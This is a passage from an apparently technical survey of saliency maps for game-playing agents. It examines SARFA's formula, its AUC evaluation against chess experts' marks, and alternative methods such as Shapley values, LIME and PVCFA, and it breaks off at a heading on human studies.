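Suppose the chosen action has a Q-value of 2 and the only alternative has a Q-value of 1. If the chosen action's value falls by 2, the values become 0 and 1. If the alternative's value rises by 2, they become 2 and 3. In both cases, the chosen action's softmax probability drops from 0.73 to 0.27 and the SARFA score is 0.63. SARFA therefore can't distinguish a feature that supports the chosen action from one that holds back the only alternative.

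Chess positions can come close to this. A player in check must respond to it and may have only two or three legal moves. A perturbation can also create the problem by making moves illegal.

### Moves that become illegal

Removing a white rook also removes all of its moves from the comparison. In the chess puzzle, this would leave only the bishop move and the pawn push, with Q-values of 2 and 0. Without the rook move, the bishop move's share in the original state is 0.88 instead of 0.67. The scores of different pieces on the same map therefore start from different shares.

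Other removals can eliminate many moves at once. If a white pawn shields the king from a black rook, removing the pawn puts the king in check, which makes most of White's moves illegal. SARFA then compares only the few legal moves that are left.

The formula can't be used if removing a piece makes the chosen move illegal, because P(s′,â) then doesn't exist. Removing the piece that moves always makes it illegal, and so does removing the target of a pawn capture, since a pawn can move diagonally only to capture.

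The paper doesn't give a rule for scoring a piece whose removal makes the chosen move illegal, but its map of the queen sacrifice shades the queen that makes the move, so that piece must have been scored somehow. One possibility is to give the illegal move a share of 0. Δp then equals the whole original share, and the moving piece will usually be among the most salient. This is correct but trivial, since a bishop move obviously needs a bishop. A map could leave the moving piece unscored and lose very little. Leaving out a captured piece would be worse, since capturing it may be the main reason for the move.

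### Agents that do not output Q-values

Although SARFA needs Q-values, several of the agents in Puri and colleagues' own experiments don't output any.

The Atari agents are Greydanus and colleagues' A3C networks, and the SARFA paper doesn't specify what replaces the Q-values for them. The obvious candidates are the logits, which would make P(s,â) the probability that the agent plays the chosen action and Δp the fall in that probability.

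This makes the score's meaning clearer than it is with Q-values, but also changes it. Logits aren't estimates of return, so the map explains how strongly the agent prefers an action rather than how much better it expects the action to be. Using logits also makes the score insensitive when the agent is nearly certain. When the logits change from 10, 0 and 0 to 8, 0 and 0, as in the earlier example, SARFA's score is only about 0.001. Huber and colleagues avoided this question by training agents with a deep Q-network, which outputs a Q-value for each action.

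Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10, which evaluates positions with a heuristic formula and searches ahead with alpha-beta pruning. Pruning saves time by abandoning a move once the search shows it is worse than one already found, so an ordinary search produces an exact score for the best move but not for all the others. SARFA requires a score for every alternative, so the program has to make the engine evaluate each legal move separately, before and after every removal.

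The resulting scores also need converting, because chess engines usually report either an advantage in hundredths of a pawn or the number of moves to a forced checkmate. Entering a two-pawn advantage as 200 instead of 2 multiplies the score by 100, which is the difference between the rows for factors of 1 and 100 in the table above. A forced checkmate has no value in pawns, so the program has to assign it a number. If that number is very large, the mating move gets almost all of the softmax probability. The SARFA paper doesn't give its conversion, so nobody can reproduce its chess scores from the published formula alone.

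A natural solution is to convert the engine's evaluation into a probability of winning, which puts checkmate on the same scale as all other evaluations. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* uses this scale for another method that removes pieces. In its example, White's evaluation is 50% with a rook on e3 and 27.7% without it.

If these probabilities were put straight into SARFA, the softmax would treat them as nearly equal, because they all lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that one move wins for certain and 29 others lose for certain. The winning move's softmax share is only 0.09. If a perturbation turns that certain win into a certain loss, the share falls to 0.03 and SARFA's score is only about 0.10. The softmax therefore needs a temperature well below 1 when it is applied to winning probabilities.

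### Continuous actions

SARFA needs a finite list of actions for its softmax. A robot arm has no such list, because its action is a set of numbers, such as how far to move and turn the gripper. A programmer could sample some alternative movements and estimate a Q-value for each, but the map would then depend on the sample.

One way around this is to score changes in the action itself. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a method for controllers that steer by camera images. The method covers patches of the image, scores each pixel by the average change in the action across the patches that include it, and rescales the scores in each image to between 0 and 1. Like the policy-change score, this measures the size of a change without comparing the chosen action with any alternative.

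In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a gradient instead. They study vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output robot movements. They mainly propose a way to adjust a model's internal calculations so that the robot's movements depend more on the object it is supposed to handle. They use the saliency map as one check on whether the adjustment works.

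The model outputs a short series of actions at once, each of them a vector. Zhao and colleagues first average the series into a single vector u. They then compute a score g, which is the length of u along its own direction d:

g = u · d, where d = u / (‖u‖ + ε) and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

They hold d fixed and take the derivative of g with respect to every pixel. A pixel's saliency is the size of this derivative, combined over the colour channels. It measures how strongly a small change in the pixel would lengthen or shorten the robot's movement in the direction already chosen.

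The map is specific to the chosen action in this sense, but it overlooks changes of direction. Suppose u is (1, 0), a movement of one unit straight ahead. If a small change in one pixel adds 0.1 to the forward movement, the vector becomes (1.1, 0) and g rises by 0.1. If a small change in another pixel adds 0.1 sideways, the vector becomes (1, 0.1). Its component along the original direction is still 1, so that pixel gets no saliency, although it may steer the gripper towards the correct object. Letting d vary wouldn't help, because a slight turn of d is at right angles to u and has almost no effect on g. The occlusion method would detect both changes.

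Averaging the actions can also hide information. If the gripper moves left and then the same distance right, the movements cancel out and u reflects neither.

Zhao and colleagues measure the fraction of each map's total saliency that falls on the object the robot is supposed to handle. They compared a model called π0.5 with and without their adjustment on five groups of simulated tasks, and the adjustment increased this fraction in all five. When they covered the object with the image's average colour, the model's internal state changed more with the adjustment than without it. By both measures, the adjusted model is more sensitive to the object.

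Greater sensitivity didn't reliably make the robot more successful. The adjustment raised π0.5's average success rate from 48.2% to 50.1%, mostly because success on one group of tasks rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. In three of the other four groups, success fell slightly even though more of the saliency was on the right object.

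## Agreement with pieces marked by chess experts

To measure how often a saliency method shades the right pieces, Puri and colleagues took 100 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single correct move. They asked three experts to mark the pieces important for playing that move. The experts all had an Elo rating (the usual measure of playing strength) above 2200, roughly master level. A piece counts as important if at least two experts marked it.

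The vote produces one yes-or-no list per puzzle, so a program can compare any method's scores with the list without consulting the experts again. It also discards detail, since a piece marked by one expert counts the same as a piece marked by none. Other researchers can get the puzzles from the web page *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020). mrcMlnr has since run a newer method on them in *PVCFA*, and a thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, tests another on a set of 102 puzzles.

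### ROC curves

The experts either marked a piece or didn't, while a saliency method gives each piece a number. One could compare the two by treating every piece above some cutoff as marked, but the result would depend on the cutoff. An ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve avoids this by showing the results at every cutoff.

Suppose a position has five pieces besides the kings, and the experts marked White's bishop and knight. The scores below are invented. Each row lowers the cutoff just far enough to shade one more piece.

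| Piece | Experts' vote | Score | Important pieces shaded so far | Unimportant pieces shaded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White bishop | Important | 0.9 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Black pawn | Unimportant | 0.6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| White knight | Important | 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Black rook | Unimportant | 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| White queen | Unimportant | 0 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The curve plots the share of important pieces shaded (upwards) against the share of unimportant pieces shaded (to the right). It rises to 1/2, runs right to 1/3, rises to 1 and then runs right to the end. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is

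1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6 ≈ 0.83.

The ROC AUC is also the probability that a randomly picked important piece scores above a randomly picked unimportant one, with ties counting as half. Here the important piece scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives the same value, 5/6. The exception is the knight, which scores below the black pawn. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.

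AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In the chess puzzle from the earlier sections, suppose the experts mark the white knight but not the black pawn, the white queen or the distant black rook. SARFA gets a perfect AUC of 1 because it ranks the knight highest, even though it scores the pawn at 0.65 and the knight at only 0.73. The Q-difference score gets 0.83 because the knight ties with the queen. The policy-change score, computed on Q-values, gets 0.17, and the value-change score gets 0 because it ranks the knight last.

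### SARFA's score of 0.92

On the 100 puzzles, SARFA's AUC is 0.92. Puri and colleagues report that SARFA identifies the experts' pieces better than the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues. They plot curves for all three methods but give a number in the text only for SARFA.

An AUC of 0.92 still allows conspicuous mistakes. A position with 4 important and 16 unimportant pieces has 64 pairs of one important and one unimportant piece. If one irrelevant pawn outranks all four important pieces and everything else is in order, only four pairs are wrong. The AUC is then 0.94, which is higher than SARFA's overall result, even though the darkest piece on the map is the wrong one. People probably notice the darkest pieces first, so it would also help to know how often those pieces are on the experts' list.

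The comparison lacks a baseline that ignores the engine. In the same position, a map that shades only the piece making the move would score 0.63, assuming the experts marked that piece. Also shading the piece it attacks would raise the score to 0.75 if the experts marked both. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* (2019) describes slightly more detailed maps of this kind, which a program makes from game records alone. They highlight the squares a piece leaves and lands on, with the path between them in a fainter shade. The maps were made to train a network to predict where players look, but as a baseline they could show how much of SARFA's 0.92 comes from knowing the move.

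The AUC also depends on whether the program counts empty squares. Puri and colleagues treat the 64 squares as features, but they describe each score as belonging to the piece on a square, which suggests that they left out the empty ones. Including empty squares would make the task much easier. If a method's AUC is 0.80 among the 20 pieces above, adding 44 empty squares with a score of 0 raises it to 0.95, provided that every important piece scores above 0.

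Rescaling the scores can also change the AUC. Puri and colleagues scaled the scores to between 0 and 1 before drawing the curves, but don't say whether they did so separately for each puzzle. Suppose an important piece and an unimportant piece score 0.3 and 0.1 in one puzzle, and 0.9 and 0.5 in another. Each puzzle has an AUC of 1 by itself, but a single curve for all four pieces has an AUC of 0.75, because the important piece with 0.3 ranks below the unimportant piece with 0.5. Dividing each puzzle's scores by its highest score raises the combined AUC to 1.

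### Comparing parts of the formula

Puri and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or replacing parts of their method to find out what each contributes. They repeated the test with Δp alone, with K alone, and with the average, geometric mean and minimum of the two in place of the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean gave the best result. They present this comparison as curves, as they do the comparison with earlier methods.

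Four invented pieces illustrate how the other formulas can go wrong. The experts would mark the first two.

| Effect of the piece | Δp | K | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports only the chosen move | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Supports the two best moves | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Holds back a weak alternative | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
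| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **AUC** | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Δp alone ranks the third piece first. K alone and the average both rank the piece with no effect too high. The minimum equals Δp whenever K is larger, so here it barely improves on Δp alone. The geometric and harmonic means both rank the pieces correctly, and their scores are fairly close, so the choice between them should matter least.

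Comparing SARFA with Δp alone is the most important test of its central idea, because it isolates what relevance adds to specificity. How much it adds depends on the positions, since D has little effect when Δp is small. To reverse the order of two pieces with Δp of 0.5 and 0.4, D has to differ by more than 0.5. For pieces with Δp of 0.10 and 0.05, it has to differ by more than 10, which will almost never happen.

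Puri and colleagues compared all six formulas on the same 100 puzzles that produced the 0.92. If the comparison influenced their choice of formula, the 0.92 is slightly too high, because the best of several formulas on one set of puzzles usually does a little worse on new ones. But they also had a theoretical reason to choose the harmonic mean, and they compared only six formulas, so the effect is probably small.

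### Removing an unimportant piece

A good map shouldn't change much when an irrelevant piece is removed. To test this, Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts hadn't marked from each puzzle, then recomputed SARFA's maps and AUC. They repeated the test with a random piece that SARFA had rated as not salient. The AUC was 0.92 both times, the same as on the original puzzles, and they conclude that the maps are robust.

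The overall AUC can stay the same while individual maps change a lot. It would still be 0.92 if half the maps improved by 0.05 and the other half got worse by 0.05. A single position's AUC can also stay the same when its map changes. If the bishop and the knight in the five-piece example swap scores, the most salient piece changes, but the AUC is still 0.83. A stricter test would compare each piece's score in every puzzle before and after the removal, and report the largest changes as well as the average.

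Some maps should change when an unmarked piece is removed, because the removal can change the best move. In the running chess puzzle, experts might well leave the black pawn unmarked, yet removing it makes the rook move best. The experts' list would then explain a move the engine no longer plays. The paper doesn't specify whether SARFA kept explaining the original move in such cases or switched to the new one.

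Choosing the piece by SARFA's own scores avoids most of these cases, but not all. If two knights guard the bishop's new square, SARFA gives both a low score. Removing one makes the other essential, so its score should rise sharply, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong.

### The limits of experts' marks

The AUC measures plausibility, so a map that an expert drew without consulting the engine could score 1.

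The difference between plausibility and fidelity is smaller in these puzzles than in a game like Pong. A forced win depends on particular pieces, and an engine that finds the win by searching ahead has to take them into account. In the queen sacrifice that Puri and colleagues show, Stockfish would have no checkmate to find if the white bishop didn't guard g6. But the engine also searches lines that no person would consider, and a distant pawn may matter in one of them. A faithful map might highlight that pawn and score lower because the experts didn't mark it.

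Puri and colleagues don't report how often the three experts agreed, so it's hard to know how good 0.92 is. An expert's own marks are a yes-or-no map, and the AUC of such a map is the average of two shares, the important pieces it marks and the unimportant pieces it leaves unmarked. In the position with 4 important and 16 unimportant pieces, an expert who marks three of the important ones and one of the others gets

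½ × (3/4 + 15/16) ≈ 0.84.

If experts typically did this well, SARFA would match the majority better than a typical panel member does, but if they nearly always agreed, it would fall short of them. Anyone with the three original lists could settle this by scoring each expert, and SARFA, against the other two experts.

With only three experts, the majority vote also lets in a good deal of chance. Suppose each expert independently has a 40% chance of marking a debatable piece. At least two of them will mark it with a probability of

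3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ ≈ 0.35,

so about a third of such pieces end up on the list, and a second panel would often choose different ones.

The tactical puzzles leave out most of what happens in a chess game, so a high AUC on them is weak evidence of how well SARFA explains quiet moves. In a quiet position, several moves may be almost equally good and the reasons for preferring one are vague, such as a slightly better square for a knight. Experts would probably agree less about which pieces matter. The Q-values would also be closer together, and SARFA's results depend most on small differences when the Q-values are close.

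The experts marked the pieces that matter for the correct move in each puzzle, so their markings can't be used to test explanations of an agent's mistakes. The markings also don't apply to every kind of piece score. For example, *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* scores pieces by their contribution to the engine's evaluation rather than to its choice of move.

Puri and colleagues never remove a king, because the resulting position would be illegal, so SARFA can't measure a king's importance. In a checkmate puzzle, though, an expert could reasonably mark the king about to be mated. The paper doesn't explain how the test treats such a mark.

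### Eye movements as a standard

*Chess Saliency Dataset* describes the experts' marks as showing what they "actually pay attention to". What a person lists may differ from what they looked at while solving the puzzle, which eye-tracking cameras can record. In *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan tracked the eye movements of 30 people as they worked on 15 puzzles. Successful players tended to look at the critical areas of the board. Of 26 measures based on important squares, 11 were statistically significant.

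Eye tracking covers empty squares, such as a king's possible escape square, which a list of pieces leaves out. But people also look at moves they go on to reject, so a long look at a piece doesn't mean that it supports the chosen move. They can also rely on pieces they hardly look at. *Deep learning investigation for chess player attention prediction* notes that players don't need to check the kings' positions as often as those of other pieces. A saliency map that correctly highlights a king could therefore score worse when compared with eye-tracking data.

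### The rules of chess as a standard

Mücke and Pfahler, in *Check Mate* (2022), used the rules of chess instead of human judgement to derive explanations for 30 million positions from Lichess games. They sorted the positions into checkmate, check without checkmate, and no check. For checkmate, the explanation is the set of pieces whose removal would end the checkmate. Mücke and Pfahler knew of no earlier use of chess as a benchmark for explanations, although Puri and colleagues had released their puzzles two years before.

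They trained a network to classify the positions and compared eight kinds of saliency map with the rule-based explanations. The network was 99% accurate on positions held back from training. The table gives four of the results for checkmate. Occlusion blanks out one part of the input at a time, which on this board means removing a piece. The other three methods use gradients.

| Method | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance |
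|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 | 0.30 |
| Guided Grad-CAM (first layer) | 3.0 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 10.2 | 0.05 |
| Plain gradient | 14.2 | 0.53 |

Mücke and Pfahler conclude that integrated gradients come closest to the rules on checkmate. This is true by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the scores. A map whose scores run up to 7 is far from an explanation made of zeros and ones, even if it highlights exactly the right squares. Occlusion is by far the closest by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Occlusion would probably also do best by AUC, which doesn't depend on scale either.

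Occlusion has an advantage in this kind of test because it scores pieces by removing them one at a time, which is also how the rules determine which pieces are essential. If the network classifies the altered positions correctly, occlusion's results must agree with the rules. SARFA would have the same advantage.

In one checkmate, a black queen attacks the white king, a black pawn guards an escape square and a white pawn blocks another. The gradient maps highlight the king and the queen but give the two pawns little weight. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the pawns' role is harder to recognise because it requires looking a move ahead. But occlusion agrees closely with the rules across the checkmate positions, so removing an essential piece usually changes the network's output, and the gradient maps seem to miss this dependence.

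For positions without check, the explanation is the squares that the opponent controls, and no method's map correlates usefully with it. Many of those squares are empty, so occlusion has nothing to remove from them. The network may also recognise these positions in some other way, as Mücke and Pfahler suggest. They propose replacing the network with a program that applies the rules perfectly, so that any mismatch between map and explanation would come from the saliency method.

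Their dataset doesn't test whether a map is specific to a chosen move, because the network classifies positions instead of choosing moves. A similar rule would work for mate-in-one puzzles, where a program could list the pieces whose removal stops the move from being mate. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, uses the course of play instead. The thesis looks at positions four half-moves before a win and examines how much saliency a method gives to the piece that will make the winning move.

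## Ways of altering the state and later variants for chess

Every saliency score depends on what replaces the feature being scored. Puri and colleagues say that a perturbation should remove information without adding any. They blur patches of the screen in Atari games and remove pieces in chess and Go, but neither method fully meets this standard. The choice of perturbation also determines which parts of a state can get a score.

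### Blurring, covering and removing

The table shows five neighbouring pixels from each of three parts of an invented game screen, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A program can alter the middle three pixels by painting them black, painting them grey, or blurring them, which replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours.

| Part of the screen | Original | Black paint | Grey paint | Blur |
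|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½, ½, 0 | 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 |
| Empty background | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½, ½, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Inside a brick wall | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, ½, ½, ½, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

In Breakout, painting over part of the screen in black can erase the ball, but it leaves what looks like a hole when applied to the brick wall. Strong agents try to dig a tunnel through the bricks, so a high saliency score there could mean that the agent reacted to the hole. Grey paint adds a visible object everywhere, even where the screen was empty. Computational tests on Atari agents, described later, measure how much the colour matters.

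The blur adds the least to the image, but it doesn't change the inside of the wall. Those pixels score 0 for any agent and under any scoring rule, so the map may outline the wall and leave its middle blank. A wider blur reaches further in, but it still doesn't change the middle of a large enough area of one colour. A blank region on a blur map can therefore mean either that the agent ignored the region or that the blur didn't change it.

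Removing a chess piece leaves an empty square, which is a normal part of the game, but it also opens any lines the piece was blocking. Suppose a white pawn protects the chosen move's destination square but also blocks a white rook that could support the move. Removing the pawn lowers the move's Q-value by 1 because the protection is lost, and raises it by 1 because the rook's line opens. The pawn therefore scores 0, although it affects the move in two ways.

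### Empty squares

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces can't give a score to an empty square. This matters in chess, where a rook move often works only because a whole file is open. They suggest adding pieces to the board as well as removing them.

SARFA's formula suits this better than the Q-difference score. Suppose the chosen action is a rook move with a Q-value of 2, the alternatives have Q-values of 1 and 0, and a pawn on the open file would lower the rook move's Q-value by 2. A white pawn would also raise every Q-value by about 1 because it gives White extra material, and a black pawn would lower every Q-value by about 1.

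| Pawn added to the file | New Q-values | Q-difference | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black | −1, 0, −1 | 3 | 0.62 |

The softmax removes the effect of the extra material, so SARFA gives the empty square the same score whichever colour blocks it. The score still depends on the type of piece, because a knight or a queen there would attack other squares as well as block the file.

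Adding pieces also takes more queries than removing them. A position with 20 pieces has 44 empty squares. Trying each of the ten kinds of non-king piece on every empty square would take up to 440 queries, compared with 18 for removing the existing non-king pieces one at a time.

### States that cannot occur

Altering a state can produce one that the game could never reach. Puri and colleagues give the examples of a chessboard without a king and a game of Pong without a paddle. A chess engine rejects the first, but a neural network processes the second like any other frame, and its output doesn't show that the frame was impossible.

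For chess, Puri and colleagues leave a piece on the board if removing it would make the position illegal. SARFA therefore can't score the kings or any enemy piece pinned to its king, although such a pinned piece is often the target of the chosen move. If White is to move, for example, removing a pinned black piece would expose the black king to check on White's turn, which the rules don't allow.

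The rook sacrifice on d6, described earlier, leads to such a position. A saliency map for the pawn advance that follows would have to leave out the pinned rook, the piece the pawn attacks.

Some altered positions are legal but very unlike any in the agent's training. Hammersborg and Strümke raise a related problem in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023). They consider perturbation methods unworkable for chess because there is no obvious way to alter a position and be sure that it stays "close" to the original. They also found that the maps from GradCAM, a popular gradient method, did not necessarily apply to the whole position. They propose a different kind of map, meant to give a guarantee about which information a network uses.

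Their objection applies more to neural networks than to engines like Stockfish 10, which searches ahead from whatever position it receives and can refute a bad move even on an unusual board. A network that rarely saw a side play on without its queen may judge such a position badly. But "unworkable" seems too strong even for networks, because an experiment could measure how often they misjudge these positions. SARFA's AUC of 0.92 against the experts' marks doesn't show whether the objection holds for networks, because the score was obtained with Stockfish and measures plausibility.

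### Two defenders

Removing features one at a time misses cases where one feature can stand in for another. In the earlier example, either of the two white knights is enough to guard the bishop's new square.

| White knights on the board | Q-values (bishop, rook, pawn) |
|---|---|
| Both | 2, 1, 0 |
| Either one alone | 2, 1, 0 |
| Neither | −1, 1, 0 |

Removing either knight alone changes none of the Q-values, so each knight's SARFA, value-change and Q-difference scores are all 0. A reader of the map would conclude that the knights have nothing to do with the bishop move. If the program removed both knights at once and scored them as a single feature, their SARFA score would be 0.73.

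The opposite error occurs if Black attacks the square twice and White needs both knights. Removing either knight lowers the bishop move's Q-value from 2 to −1, so each knight gets a Q-difference score of 3. The two scores add up to 6, although removing both knights lowers the Q-value by only 3.

Puri and colleagues say that ignoring such dependencies may lead to incorrect maps. In one of their chess examples, White's queen on d2 has to guard both g2, where Black threatens mate, and a rook on a5. Stockfish, playing Black, gives up a rook on d4, White recaptures with a pawn, and Black's bishop then attacks the queen and the rook together from b4. Shading the queen shows that it matters, but a single number can't show that it has two jobs it can't do at once.

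### The Shapley value

Shapley values deal with spare defenders by testing each piece in many different company. Start with none of the pieces, add them in a random order, and record how much the output changes when piece i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. For n pieces,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other pieces, |S| is the number of pieces in S, and f is the output to be explained. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

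Let f be the Q-value of the bishop move and treat only the two knights as removable. With n = 2, the other knight is absent in half of the orders and present in the other half, so both cases have a weight of ½. If either knight is enough, then for each knight

φ = ½ × (2 − (−1)) + ½ × (2 − 2) = 1.5.

The two values add up to 3, which is the amount the bishop move loses when both knights are removed, and each knight gets half the credit. In general, the Shapley values of all the pieces add up to the difference between the output for the full position and the output with every removable piece gone.

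If White needs both knights, the calculation becomes ½ × (−1 − (−1)) + ½ × (2 − (−1)), which is also 1.5. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish a spare defender from an indispensable one, which removing a single piece does immediately. Someone who wants to know both can also remove pieces in pairs and compute

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither).

This value is −3 if either knight is enough and +3 if White needs both. Testing pairs also takes fairly few queries. A full board has 30 pieces besides the kings, which makes 435 pairs, so 466 queries cover the original position, each removal of one piece and each removal of a pair.

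Computing an exact Shapley value for n pieces takes 2ⁿ evaluations, one for every possible set of pieces. With 14 pieces, that is 16,384 evaluations, and with 30 it is more than a billion. At a tenth of a second each, the full board would take over three years. Programs usually estimate the value from a random sample instead.

### Shapley values for a chess evaluation

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, by Francesco Spinnato (2025), applies this calculation to chess engines. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used method for computing Shapley values for a model's features. The output f is White's probability of winning, which Spinnato gets from the engine's evaluation s, in hundredths of a pawn, with the formula

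p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 s)).

An advantage of one pawn (s = 100) gives 59%. With only the kings left, the game is a draw and p is 50%.

Spinnato's simplest example has white rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen. He gives White's winning probability for all eight combinations of the three pieces.

| White's rooks | With the black queen | Without the black queen |
|---|---|---|
| e3 and e4 | 50% | 99.7% |
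| e4 only | 27.7% | 98.3% |
| e3 only | 28.3% | 98.0% |
| None | 1.7% | 50% |

With three pieces, the weights are ⅓ when i arrives first, ⅙ for each of the two ways it can arrive second, and ⅓ when it arrives last. For the rook on e4, in percentage points,

φ = ⅓ × (98.3 − 50) + ⅙ × (27.7 − 1.7) + ⅙ × (99.7 − 98.0) + ⅓ × (50 − 28.3) ≈ 28.

The other rook also gets 28 and the queen gets −56, so the three cancel out and leave the evaluation at 50%.

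The right-hand column shows a real case of two pieces that can replace each other. Without the queen, White almost surely wins with either rook. Removing the rook on e4 lowers White's chances by only 1.7 points, and removing the other lowers them by 1.4. The Shapley values calculated from the same figures are about 25 points for each rook.

However, whether the second rook counts as spare depends on whether its effect is measured in pawns or in probability of winning. By the formula above, a 99.7% chance of winning corresponds to an advantage of nearly 16 pawns, and 98.3% to about 11. Removing a rook therefore reduces White's advantage by roughly five pawns, the usual value of a rook, but lowers the probability of winning by only 1.4 percentage points.

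These values explain the position's evaluation, and they are the same whichever move White is considering. Spinnato draws this distinction too, describing SARFA as a method for explaining why an engine chose a move. An evaluation exists for almost any set of pieces, but a move exists only while the piece that makes it is on the board, so adapting Shapley values to a chosen move would be awkward. A program could keep that piece in place, but most of the alternative moves would still be missing from most of the sets.

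In the few cases where removing a piece leaves an illegal position, Spinnato gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, the program treats it as a draw. This lets it score pinned pieces, which SARFA has to skip, but both fixes affect the scores. Having the move can be worth more than the piece. If White's chances are 95% with a piece on the board and the position without it is treated as a draw, the piece gets 45 percentage points that the engine never calculated.

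The time limits may also distort the values. Stockfish gets five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. If White has a winning combination that takes several seconds to find, the engine might miss it when an irrelevant pawn is removed, and the pawn would wrongly appear important to the win. Giving every position the same time would prevent this.

Spinnato tests the method on selected positions. In one endgame, White's bishop outmanoeuvres a knight, and the bishop gets a value of 0.36 in White's favour and the knight 0.26 in Black's. In another, White's bishop is stuck behind its own pawns and gets 0.27, while Black's knight gets 0.40. Both results match what a strong player would say. In a third position, a white rook gets 0.56 and a black rook hemmed in by pawns gets 0.32. Spinnato attributes the gap to the black rook's lack of mobility, but the two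 sides also have different pawns, so the values alone don't establish that mobility is the cause. A simple check would be to move the black rook to an open file and recompute the values.

The values can also be negative for a player's own pieces. In a position that Black is winning, White's pawn on f4 gets −0.16 because it blocks White from delivering checkmate in several of the altered positions. Spinnato warns that a Shapley value doesn't predict what would happen if the piece were removed from the actual board. The difference can be large, as in the two-rook example, where one is 1.7 points and the other is 25.

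The kings stay in place throughout, so they get no Shapley value. Spinnato illustrates this limitation with a game between Khismatullin and Eljanov, in which White's best move was a quiet king move to g1, but the Shapley values can't show the king's importance.

Spinnato's program evaluates at most 10,000 altered positions. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and a position of that size takes around five minutes to analyze. This restricts the method mostly to endgames and sparse puzzles. He suggests grouping pieces to reduce the number of combinations, and leaves a controlled study with chess learners for future work.

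### Moving pieces

Researchers have also adapted perturbation maps to chess without using Shapley values. Fritz and Fürnkranz presented *Some Chess-Specific Improvements for Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps* (2021) at the IEEE Conference on Games. A University of Debrecen thesis, *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, adapts LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) to explain an agent's choice of move.

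In its usual form, LIME alters many random combinations of features, queries the model each time, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, using each feature's weight as its score. Because it alters several features at once, LIME can detect the two knights. When the four boards (both knights, each knight alone, neither) count equally in the fit, each knight gets a weight of 1.5, the same as its Shapley value. But a weighted sum can't represent that a second knight adds nothing once one is present, so it predicts a Q-value of 2.75 for the bishop move with both knights present, when the true value is 2.

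The thesis moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them. This allows it to score a king, because moving a king to a neighbouring square usually leaves a legal position. If a checkmate works with the black king on h8 but not on g8, the map can show that the king's position matters. Moving a piece also keeps the material the same, which avoids much of the shift common to the Q-values that removing a queen causes.

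The score then depends on where the piece goes. In the example where White's bishop moves to b6, the knight on a4 protects it. Moving the knight to c4 wouldn't reveal this role, because it would still protect b6, but moving it to b2 would. A fair score requires trying several destinations, and some of them give the piece a new role, such as blocking a rook.

The thesis reports that its method performs on par with the best existing techniques on 102 chess puzzles. This is a reasonable result for a method that can also score kings. An advantage would most likely appear in puzzles where a king move is vital, and an average over all the puzzles could hide it.

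### Following the expected line of play

Marco Molinari (2023) proposed PVCFA (Principal Variation Context Feature Attribution) in response to SARFA. A principal variation is the sequence of best moves that an engine expects from both sides. PVCFA perturbs the position along this sequence, and its saliency map shows the role pieces play in the whole sequence as well as in the current move.

This addresses a weakness of SARFA's maps, which shade the pieces involved in the queen sacrifice on h7 but don't show what each will do. Maps drawn for successive positions in the line could show that the rook and bishop become essential once the queen is gone.

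Molinari claims that PVCFA produces maps with objectively more information than SARFA's, and that its exploration is mathematically faster. Neither claim is about accuracy, and a map that marks more pieces could agree less with the experts. The code repository contains PVCFA's maps of the experts' puzzles, so anyone could compute their AUC and compare it with SARFA's.

The principal variation, or expected line of play, can also leave out the reason a move works. After White's bishop goes to b6, a sensible Black player won't take it with the queen, because the knight on a4 would recapture. The knight may therefore never move in the principal variation, even though the bishop move fails without it. To give the knight a high score, the program has to let Black change its reply once the knight is removed.

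## Human studies of whether the maps help people

A saliency map can match the experts' marks without helping people. Several research groups have therefore given people maps along with a task, such as solving a puzzle, predicting what an agent will do next, choosing the better of two agents or deciding how far to trust one. A map can help with one task and hinder another, because a chess puzzle has the same solution whichever engine produced the map, whereas the correct prediction is whatever the agent does, even if it blunders.

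### Solving chess puzzles

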